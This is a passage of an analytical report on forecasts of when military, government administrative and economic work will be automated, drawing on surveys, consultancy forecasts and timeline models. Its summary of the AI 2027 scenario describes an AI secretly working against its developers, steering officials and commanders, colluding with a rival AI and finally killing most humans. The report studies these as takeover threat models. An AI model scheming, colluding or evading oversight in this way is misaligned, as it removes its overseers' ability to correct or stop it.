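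This decision delays the automation of lethal force only slightly. The text is not due until late 2028, about a year after the US command is supposed to open. By then armies may have bought large numbers of autonomous drones and be reluctant to give them up. A binding rule would matter more, and 61% of IST respondents thought the United States should seek arms control agreements on AI weapons. But such a rule would do little to slow the automation of analysis or logistics, which involve no decision to kill.

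After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

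If both governments keep this commitment, it should delay the automation of command more than that of any other function, because each would have less reason to fear that the other was removing people from its decisions. But neither can easily check what happens inside the other's command systems. The word "involved" could also describe either an officer who studies a strike for an hour or one who approves hundreds a day without reading them, and only the first is in a position to refuse.

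## What is forecast for government administration

Few forecasts give dates for the automation of government administration. Those that do come mostly from consulting and research firms, predict how widely governments will use AI, and give no probabilities. Researchers have put more effort into estimating how much government work machines could do, but most of those estimates have no dates.

### The few forecasts with dates

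The most recent forecasts come from Gartner, a firm that advises executives on technology. Gartner (2026) predicts that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. Gartner (2025) predicted that the share of government agencies worldwide using agents to automate more than half of their transactions with citizens would rise from under 10% in 2025 to 60% by 2029.

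A government seems to count toward the 80% figure as soon as agents make some of its routine decisions, so the figure is less dramatic than it looks. A country whose agents only renewed parking permits would count as much as one whose agents awarded pensions. The forecast for 2029 is more informative because it sets a minimum share of transactions.

Gartner has probably become more optimistic since March 2024, when it expected fewer than 25% of government organizations to offer citizens services based on generative AI by 2027, because of fear of public failure and a lack of community trust (Gartner, 2024). That forecast and the one for 2029 could still both come true if use spread very fast in between. Gartner still expects officials to be involved. *Governments to deploy AI agents, tighten oversight by 2029* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that 70% of agencies will require explainable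 AI and a human in the loop by 2029.

Deloitte's *Automation set to transform public services* (2016) estimated that machines could take over up to 861,000 UK public-sector jobs by 2030, or 16% of the workforce, which implies a total of about 5.4 million. By June 2026, ten years into the 14-year forecast, the workforce had grown to 6.21 million, according to ONS's *Public sector employment, UK* (2026). This comparison is a rough check on the forecast, because some of the growth may come from organizations that moved between the public and private sectors, and governments may have automated some jobs while hiring for others.

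Forecasting platforms provide little information about the automation of government administration. On December 5, 2026, none of the questions on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* concerned government clerks or automated official decisions. Good Judgment Open's *How many civilian federal employees, excluding the US Postal Service* (2025) was about the effect of the Trump administration's spending cuts, not of AI.

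Surveys of officials tend to cover current use, and even that is hard to measure. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* cites an October 2023 survey in which mayors reported that only 2% of cities used AI, and a September 2024 survey of senior government workers in which more than half used it regularly. AI spread between the two surveys, but the mayors may also have missed staff using chatbots on their own initiative. Anyone who checks Gartner's forecast in 2028 will also have to decide what counts as use.

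### How one study arrived at 84%

Straub, Hashem and colleagues estimated in *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) that 84% of complex transactions between the public and UK central government are "highly automatable". They did the study at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

They began with a list of 377 online services, such as applying for a passport, that civil servants maintain. They found recorded transaction numbers for 118 services, many of them dating from 2017 or earlier, and estimated the rest from visits to each service's web page. The total came to about 965 million transactions a year, of which more than 600 million were checks on whether a vehicle was taxed.

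Next they picked out the 201 services in which an official body has to make a decision. These accounted for 143 million transactions, or 15% of the total. For each service, a team member read the web page, followed the application process and inferred what officials would have to do, choosing from 193 tasks in an international classification of occupations. The average service involved about seven tasks. The most common included filing documents and checking that information is accurate.

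The team then labeled each task as routine or non-routine. In the economic theory they used, a task is routine if explicit rules can describe it. A service with R routine tasks and N non-routine ones gets a score of:

A = R / (R + N)

Following earlier research, a service counted as highly automatable if it scored at least 0.75. Of the 201 services, 149 met this threshold. Those services handled 84% of the 143 million transactions, or about 120 million.

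If six of a service's eight tasks are routine, it scores 0.75 and all its transactions count as highly automatable, even though officials still do two tasks that rules cannot describe. If only five are routine, none of its transactions count. The result does not depend heavily on this cutoff, since services scoring at least 0.9 still handled 69% of the transactions.

Giving each task equal weight is a bigger problem. If the six routine tasks take a minute each and the other two take half an hour each, routine work takes up only 9% of the official's time. Straub and colleagues had no data on how long tasks take, did not consult the people who run the services, and could not tell how much of the work software already does.

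The study leaves out most of the state, including local government, the police and the health service, and covers only the transactions that start a service. For example, it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the work of maintaining almost 1.4 million existing claims. The 84% is therefore a share of one kind of transaction. Straub and colleagues also say they do not believe AI could directly replace the staff involved.

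### What it would take to turn a percentage into a date

Other estimates are lower, largely because they measure different things. In *Mapping the potential*, Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues (2025) matched records of how British public-sector workers spend their time to what generative AI can do. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, scored the tasks in occupations worldwide, in public and private employment, and Párraga Pérez (2025) summarizes the results in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*.

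| Study | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Straub and colleagues, 2024 | Complex transactions with UK central government that consist mostly of routine tasks | 84% |
| Onslow and colleagues, 2025 | British public-sector working time that generative AI could support | 41% |
| ILO, 2025 | Workers worldwide in jobs with some exposure to generative AI | 25% |
| ILO, 2025 | Workers worldwide in the most exposed jobs | 3.3% |

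In *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the ILO ranks clerical jobs among the most exposed in its index, but expects generative AI to transform more jobs than it replaces.

None of these percentages is tied to a year, so to get a date from the 84%, a forecaster would have to assume when AI will be reliable enough. Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates of 88% to 97% per task for 2030. If errors are independent, AI would then complete between 41% (0.88⁷) and 81% (0.97⁷) of seven-task cases without a mistake. A government might accept that error rate for parking permits but not for disability benefits.

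The forecaster would also need an assumption about how fast agencies can install the systems. *AI impact at scale*, a survey of 200 US federal employees by the consultancy ICF, found that projects took 6.7 months to go from concept to working prototype and another 10 to 17 months to reach full use, a total of up to two years. If each of the UK's 149 services took two years, automating them all would take 60 years at five services at a time, or six years at fifty at a time.

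Government services also change while the work of automating them goes on. Straub and colleagues found that many services had not existed a few years earlier, such as those created for COVID-19 and Brexit. They therefore recommend automating general procedures, such as document checks, instead of individual services. A tool that worked across a hundred services would make automation happen much sooner.

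Finally, the forecaster would have to say whether officials must still approve each case, since they keep their leverage if so.

### Which government work machines could take over first

Government administration includes routine processing, advice, discretionary decisions and coercive enforcement, and the sources expect very different things of each.

In almost every forecast, routine processing is automated first. Deloitte gave administrative and operative jobs in the public sector a 77% chance of automation, compared with 23% for jobs that depend on personal contact, such as teaching and social work. It projected that local government administrative jobs would fall from 87,000 in 2015 to 4,000 in 2030. A consultant quoted by Governing, a magazine for US state and local officials, expected automation to start with eligibility checks and other work that follows set rules.

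Older and newer sources differ on how much AI will affect advisory work. In 2016, before language models could draft a policy memo, Deloitte gave jobs that mostly require strategic thinking and complex reasoning only a 14% chance of automation. Onslow and colleagues found that generative AI could support 46% of the activities of staff away from the front line, compared with 38% for frontline staff. Officials can also start using AI for advice without waiting for a new system. In *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector*, Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 938 UK professionals in education, health, social work and the emergency services. According to Whittaker's summary, 22% actively used generative AI and 16% feared that it would replace them.

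A minister who relies on AI for advice still makes the decision, so automating advice may face fewer legal obstacles than automating decisions. Advisers could then lose influence well before the officials who sign decision letters, even if the advisers' work is harder. None of these sources gives a date for that, though some scenarios in the next section include AI advisers.

Discretionary decisions, in which an official must weigh circumstances that the rules do not settle, come later. In the study by Straub and colleagues, appeals against visa and immigration decisions were among the least automatable services, and benefits were among the least automatable topics. But their method assumes that machines cannot exercise judgment, which is no longer a safe assumption. When they re-examined 20 services with few routine tasks, they rated the potential of generative AI as medium for 14 and high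 for one.

The law may protect these decisions from automation for longer than technical difficulty does, but legal limits vary, as they did between Sweden's national agencies and its municipalities. A commentator in CUHK's *Can machines do the work of civil servants* (2025) expects AI to shrink the public workforce but people to remain the "final arbiters in complex decisions". Onslow and colleagues urge particular care with decisions that affect a person's liberty or wellbeing. These are views about who should be responsible, and a legislature could change the rules.

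Coercive enforcement, such as arrests, evictions and imprisonment, will probably be automated last. Metaculus forecasters expect the number of US law enforcement workers to grow by about 3% between 2025 and 2035, while total employment falls by about 2%. The law enforcement forecast is very uncertain, and the middle half of the combined forecast runs from a 5% fall to a 15% rise. Like the economists' forecast for military jobs, this one is about the number of workers, not what machines could do.

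Detecting offenses is much easier to automate than making arrests. Straub and colleagues attribute the huge number of vehicle tax checks partly to cameras that read license plates automatically. If software also issued the fine and deducted it from the driver's wages, the state would need officers only for the few people it could not collect from this way. Police could lose some of their power to refuse orders long before robots can make arrests.

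### Why government could lead or lag private firms

One argument for government automating first is that much of its work consists of applying written rules to standard forms, and the same few tasks recur across departments. Another is that a head of government can order every ministry to automate at once, which nobody can do for an economy of competing firms.

In spring 2026 the United Arab Emirates set a target of moving half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. It will judge ministers partly on how quickly they do it, which gives officials an incentive to count services generously. The government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees to work with the agents, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*,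 so it does not seem to expect to do without these employees soon.

By contrast, Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) forecasts that the US federal government will probably fall further behind private firms in adopting AI. It cites scarce technical staff, slow procurement, old computer systems, scattered data and burdensome legal requirements. Officials also gain little from a successful experiment and risk blame for a failed one, while a firm that falls behind may go out of business. If AI improves at an accelerating rate, even a delay of fixed length leaves a growing gap in capability.

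Later evidence mostly supports this list of obstacles. In a Gartner survey of 138 people in government organizations worldwide, 41% cited siloed strategies and 31% old systems as obstacles, IT-Online reports. Gallup found that in US organizations that had adopted AI and whose managers supported it, 65% of public-sector employees used it frequently, compared with 80% in the private sector. But the delay may not be permanent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal adoption had sped up, though a handful of large agencies accounted for most of it.

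The US Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, according to Forethought, although it has historically made up a minority of federal spending on information technology. This suggests that military automation is ahead of administrative automation in the United States, but the contract figures don't distinguish software that helps an analyst from software that replaces one.

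Forethought also warns that agencies that are slow to automate might later do so in a rush, after a crisis or a change of priorities, with little time for testing and few staff who understand the systems. In that case officials would keep their leverage longer than office workers in private firms but then lose it faster, with less time to secure safeguards in return.

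## Scenarios with dates: AI 2027 and its authors' later forecasts

A government that hurriedly hands responsibility to AI is central to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario with dates. The scenario describes how AI could overtake people at all cognitive work by the end of 2027 and make almost everyone's work unnecessary about two years later. It covers companies, armies and governments, so it gives a single order for the automation of all three, with reasons for that order.

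The authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. They started from early 2025, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and rewrote the story many times until they found it plausible. They then added a second ending, and recommend neither ending. Lifland, one of the authors, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He adds that specific detail makes a story more useful but less likely to come true.

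AI 2027's authors were much more confident in the scenario up to the end of 2026 than in what follows. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, though the authors thought this could happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, it would take until about the end of 2031.

### From automated coding to a divided committee

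AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. OpenBrain trains its AI to do AI research first, because that will speed up everything else. By late 2026, AI can do much of what junior programmers do, and their job market is in turmoil. The Pentagon starts to buy AI for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but slow procurement delays adoption.

In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which does the programming for AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human. By June most of the company's staff can no longer contribute usefully, although research would still slow by half without human staff. In August a "superhuman AI researcher" can do all the cognitive work of AI research. By October AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has created new jobs, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage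 point in a year.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's employees keep some influence for a few months after the company has mostly stopped needing their work. In May the company sidelines or fires some of them over security worries, with little harm to its research. Yet in October, when the White House considers replacing the company's chief executive, it backs off after intense employee protests.

That same month, a whistleblower leaks evidence that the newest AI is secretly working against its developers. A joint committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a different ending for each result.

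### The order in the two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI designs a successor to serve its own goals, and the successor is superintelligent by December 2027. Cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress consult it for hours a day, and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they overcome their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories, free of much of the usual regulation. People realize in 2029 that they are obsolete, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly all of them.

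In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down the suspect AI and trains a weaker one whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence arrives only four months later than in the race ending, but it obeys the committee.

| Event | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| AI advises national leaders | December 2027 | February 2028 |
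| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Advanced AI deployed across the military | From mid-2028 | By May 2028 |
| Robot output of a million a month | End of 2028 | Mid-2028 (projected) |
| Most human work unnecessary | 2029 | A few years after 2029 |

In both endings, automation begins with the jobs of junior programmers. Decisions at the top of government pass to AI within months, the armed forces follow, and most jobs are automated last, once there are enough robots. "Government" here means leaders and their advisers. AI 2027 says little about routine administration, though its account of October 2028 mentions superintelligent bureaucrats at the agency that approves new drugs.

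Leaders turn to AI for advice early because they only have to start asking it questions, and rivals soon outperform those who refuse. Taking advice this way avoids many of the obstacles that Forethought expects to slow federal agencies. Once leaders rely on the AI, they can order the army to adopt it and exempt its factories from regulation, so automating government decisions brings about the later steps.

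Kokotajlo and colleagues answer doubts that any AI could talk a whole government into this by arguing that the story would work even if the AI were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, since officials already want to believe the AI is safe and fear losing to China. That is a reasonable explanation of why officials would take an AI's advice. It is less convincing as an explanation of why they would take people out of military command, which the security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology mostly opposed for the gravest uses of force.

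In the race ending, humans also lose control before they become dispensable. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people could plausibly have kept control. The army still needs soldiers then, most workers still have jobs, and humans could probably still switch the AI off. They see no reason to use this leverage, because the economy is booming and the AI seems helpful.

The slowdown ending includes a case of AI refusing orders, which suggests that replacing soldiers with AI may not give a government a more obedient army. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows with help from drones. The protesters benefit only because the Chinese AI had secretly made a deal with the American one two years earlier.

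### Whether factories can keep up

Software can improve in a week, but a new factory takes longer because it needs steel, machine tools and a power supply. Some economic models allow for this. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, adds costs for expanding computing capacity and other capital quickly. If factories expand much more slowly than AI improves, the dates in the last rows of the table should be later.

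Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the Second World War, when countries converted car plants to make aircraft and tanks. They assume that a million superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times faster by guiding every worker over the phone and tracking every delivery. They also estimate that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in under a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and the plant probably weighs less than a million tons. They infer that a fully robotic economy might double in under a year, while today's economy takes about twenty years.

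The comparison with cars is too generous, because cars cannot build another car plant. Car plants also depend on steel, batteries and chips from elsewhere, and an independent robot economy would have to reproduce those industries too. The authors accept that robots would rely on human suppliers at first, and expect AI to find and develop new mines before materials run short.

The robot numbers themselves also leave a gap. Suppose output is a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles over each year. By the end of 2029, the zones would have built:

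12 × (2 − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 17 million robots

That is about a tenth of the number of American workers. A robot working around the clock works as many hours as about four people, so 17 million could replace about 70 million workers, but in the scenario most of the new capacity goes to building more capacity. Even if output doubled every six months, the total would be only about 26 million. For people to be obsolete at physical work in 2029, the robots would have to be far more productive per hour than people, or multiply faster than this.

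In the race ending, robot production reaches a million a month in about six months. At the speed of wartime conversion, this would take two and a half years, until about the end of 2030. The slower pace would delay replacing soldiers as well as manual workers, since drones and robots both come from factories. AI advice to leaders and the automation of office work would not be delayed, so many office workers could become dispensable before most soldiers. While robots are scarce, the order of automation also depends on who gets them. In the slowdown ending, there are too few to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon has first priority.

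Manual workers could gain from the early stages. In Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030 in the most extreme scenario, which the paper compares with accounts such as *AI 2027*. In all its scenarios, employment shifts from cognitive occupations to the others, where wages grow faster than they would without AI. The race ending of *AI 2027* has a similar phase, in which displaced workers move to the new zones for very high pay. Those workers would have great leverage until the factories they built could run and reproduce without them.

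### How AI research speeds itself up

The early dates depend on AI research accelerating itself. To date each milestone, Kokotajlo and colleagues first estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one by improving software alone. They then shortened that time to allow for AI's help:

time needed ≈ time with human researchers only / progress multiplier

A multiplier of 3 means that researchers with AI make as much progress on algorithms in one week as they would in three weeks without it. The scenario's multipliers rise quickly:

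| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Time for a year's worth of human progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 4 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 3 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| September 2027 | 50 | 1 week |

The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which does not speed up in the same way. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast as usual (0.5 × 10 + 0.5).

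Computing power also limits the research itself, because ideas have to be tested in experiments. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed, yet the pace of its algorithmic progress only quadruples. Returns also diminish, because faster researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. AI 2027 allows for both limits, but the size of each is its authors' estimate. AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey disagreed with the premise that AI research will be automated early, since they expected their own job to be automated after the surgeon's.

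The group has since built a more formal AI Futures Model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use it to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. This definition is close to dispensability, because it depends on which the company would give up if it had to choose.

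They also describe a simpler version with three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding now (U₀), how many months the extra speed takes to double (d), and the speed-up that would amount to an automated coder. After t months, the speed-up is:

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

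The result depends heavily on the estimate of the present speed-up. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April 2026 survey, which puts the arrival of the automated coder in September 2027. A METR study found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, and the lower figure gives spring 2030. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The forecasters suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate the speed-up.

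The full forecasts combine this method with two others, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and on AI companies' revenue. The three authors still disagreed:

| Automated coder, August 2026 forecasts | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

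These dates assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. All three gave a real chance of automated coding in 2027, but their 90% dates differ widely, which matters to a planner who needs to know how long programmers might keep their leverage. At the time, the authors judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They now define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50%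 chance of arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was a new estimate by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

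2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

They calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

They then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
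| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the extra speed-up per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, using only runs that match the METR estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on information about the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last date moves later if the model's runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

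At the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic's overall progress would be 1.3 times its past rate. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. That is the same as the figure for May, so there would be little sign of a recent surge. At the top of the range, AI's contribution would be about 2.4, and the superhuman AI researcher could be very close.

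Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to automate than deciding what to research. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change their main conclusions. They call their analysis of why the earlier model was wrong "highly preliminary". Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of AI companies to stress-test influential models of this kind, as happens in climate science.

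The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance in the update that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and this forecast matters more for the order of automation. In spring 2026 the LEAP experts had put the chance of a somewhat less demanding milestone at only about 20% by 2039. If the November forecast is right, different kinds of desk work will become automatable within a short time of each other, as in the rising-tide pattern that Mertens and colleagues found. The forecast doesn't show that robots will arrive sooner, because the acceleration METR measured was in AI development, not in factories.

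### How a planned slowdown changes the order

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China deliberately delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 without government action. Larsen, a co-author of both scenarios, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

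Under the plan, the two countries agree on a verified ban on runaway acceleration of AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. They use the extra years to make AI safe, spread its power widely and keep the changes reversible. Most people still lose their jobs, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which implies growth of about 70% a year, even though the governments severely limit robot production.

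| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2040 |
| End of most human jobs | 2029 | A few years after 2029 | By the mid-2030s |

In the long slowdown, most jobs end before superintelligence arrives instead of after it. AI short of superintelligence is already good enough to replace most workers, and ten extra years give factories and employers time to catch up. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* lacks this effect because it delays superintelligence by only a few months. Robot production even reaches one million per month sooner in that ending than in the race ending, since the race with China continues and the special zones open earlier.

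A long slowdown should also move government and the armed forces later in the order. To keep the changes reversible, people must still be able to inspect data centers, enforce the agreement and switch machines off. Governments could still automate most of their clerical work, but they could not automate the decisions that keep AI within the agreed limits, or all of the force used to enforce those decisions. The plan therefore implies that labor will be largely automated while people still control the state. This is nearly the reverse of the race ending, in which AI takes over the state's decisions while most people still have jobs.

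Workers in *AI 2040* would therefore lose the power to strike years before superintelligence arrives. The scenario gives them a share of the new wealth through a "Citizen's Dividend", but to keep the payments coming they would have to rely on votes and on officials and soldiers who still had leverage.

The plan also needs political leaders to act early. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objects that the plan seems to assume leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that the US government will take over the AI companies. A takeover would give officials direct control of the most capable AI while most people still had jobs. Officials could then automate the state first, as in *AI 2027*, even if the agreement with China held.

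## Scenarios in which the state is automated before or after the economy

In *AI 2040*, the economy is automated before the state, while the race ending of *AI 2027* has the reverse order. Five works from 2025 give more general reasons to expect one order or the other. They seldom give dates, but they explain how automating one part of society could lead to automating the next.

### How a state could stop depending on workers

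One argument that the economy will be automated before the state begins with large companies. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect a firm to start by hiring fewer junior staff, since AI lets its existing ones do more. Promotions and departures would then reduce the number of junior staff. Later, AI would work better without interruptions from junior staff, and a recession or a bad quarter would give the firm a reason to lay them off. Middle managers and then senior managers would lose their jobs in the same way, until only the top executives remained. Drago and Laine expect this to start in white-collar firms because they think robots are further off than AGI. Manual workers would be replaced when general-purpose robots arrive.

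Healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax, which gives even a selfish government a reason to build schools and keep the courts honest. If AI companies come to produce most of a country's output, the government can fund itself by taxing them, and spending on people no longer pays for itself. Drago and Laine argue that the government would then have no financial reason to fund schools, even though parents may well still want human teachers. This is their answer to the common objection that people will always want humans to do some jobs.

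Drago and Laine compare such a government to one that lives off oil or minerals. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues look more like those of Norway, where oil provides about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75%. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

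If all other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would have to grow by a factor g to reach a share s of the total:

g = (0.885 / 0.115) × s / (1 − s)

If other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would need to grow about 3.3-fold to reach Norway's share and 23-fold to reach Saudi Arabia's 75%. The government would still collect as much from workers as before, so a general strike would cost it just as much. If total revenue stayed the same instead, corporate taxes would need to grow only 6.5-fold to reach 75%, and all other revenue would fall by about 70%. The share alone therefore doesn't show how much leverage workers have lost. Companies with thousands of employees also pay corporate tax, so the share of revenue from companies with almost no employees would be a better measure.

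*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar loss of dependence and suggests why people might not resist it in time. In its simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers would have the least reason to strike when their wages peaked, shortly before they lost their leverage. Firms also have reasons to prefer AI before it is clearly better, because employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes. People who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

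Governments would have their own reasons to automate. AI could cost less than officials in the long run and apply new regulations almost instantly. If a government can control it, AI also takes no bribes, builds no power base of its own and does not challenge orders out of personal conviction. Politicians might keep the formal power to make laws while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

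### Whether welfare, democracy or revolt could protect people

The obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, as in *AI 2040*. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this would shift people's dependence from employers to the state, giving the state economic leverage over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Drago and Laine add that office workers could lose their jobs before there is enough growth to fund a generous income for everyone, since economic models suggest that such growth will come only with general-purpose robots.

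Some countries have escaped the resource curse. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, and the country is among the richest and happiest in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and that few countries have both. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That finding is more encouraging than they suggest, because the United States is among the leaders in AI and many of the countries likely to adopt it early are established democracies.

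Autocracies have sometimes shared their oil wealth as well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person and one ruler for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog find that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

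Drago and Laine reply that the ruler's incentive to neglect people remains, that a ruler who gives in can later return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. The first two points are true of oil states today, and Oman's people still benefited. Only the third would change the outcome, and it concerns police and soldiers rather than taxes. A state that no longer needs its workers' taxes still needs people to guard its ministries and data centers, unless machines can do that too.

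The oil comparison therefore supports only the part of the argument about what happens when a government stops needing its people's taxes. Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea all still needed human soldiers and officials, so none of them shows how a government would behave if it needed nobody.

### Neither text fully commits to an order

Drago and Laine come closer to doing so. They expect "to unlock the labor-replacing impacts of AI before its other transformational impacts", but they are discussing whether AI could help societies coordinate in time, not when armies will automate. Elsewhere they expect AI and robots to replace people across the economy, the military and the bureaucracy, without saying which will come first. They give a clear order for automation within companies, but a much less clear one between companies and the state.

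*Gradual Disempowerment* covers the economy, then culture, then the state, but argues that each could independently stop serving people, and "at different rates". It also argues that trouble in any of them could spread to the others. For example, a company could use its profits to lobby for weaker laws, and a government could use its power to seize property.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the order look more certain than it is. Its flowchart of gradual disempowerment runs from widespread use of AI to lost jobs, and then to people who cannot afford to survive. The flowchart follows only the account of how AI could come to dominate the economy, so it leaves out the possibility that the state changes first.

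*Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a clearer economy-first forecast from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI after AGI arrives, in a way that ends in human extinction. Critch put most of that chance between 2030 and 2040, and thought the most likely route was the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The quoted passage does not explain how Critch arrived at these numbers.

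### What could halt an economy-first process

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. Job losses could interrupt that progress. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, so mass unemployment could reduce the sales of the companies that pay for AI, and displaced workers could vote for governments that restrict AI.

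In reply to the first point, Drago and Laine argue that an economy can do without ordinary customers. Cafe chains would close, but governments, companies and the very rich would still buy energy, land, computing power and robots from each other. This explains how such an economy could work once it exists, but does not show that investment in AI would survive the years when ordinary customers were disappearing and the new buyers had not yet replaced them.

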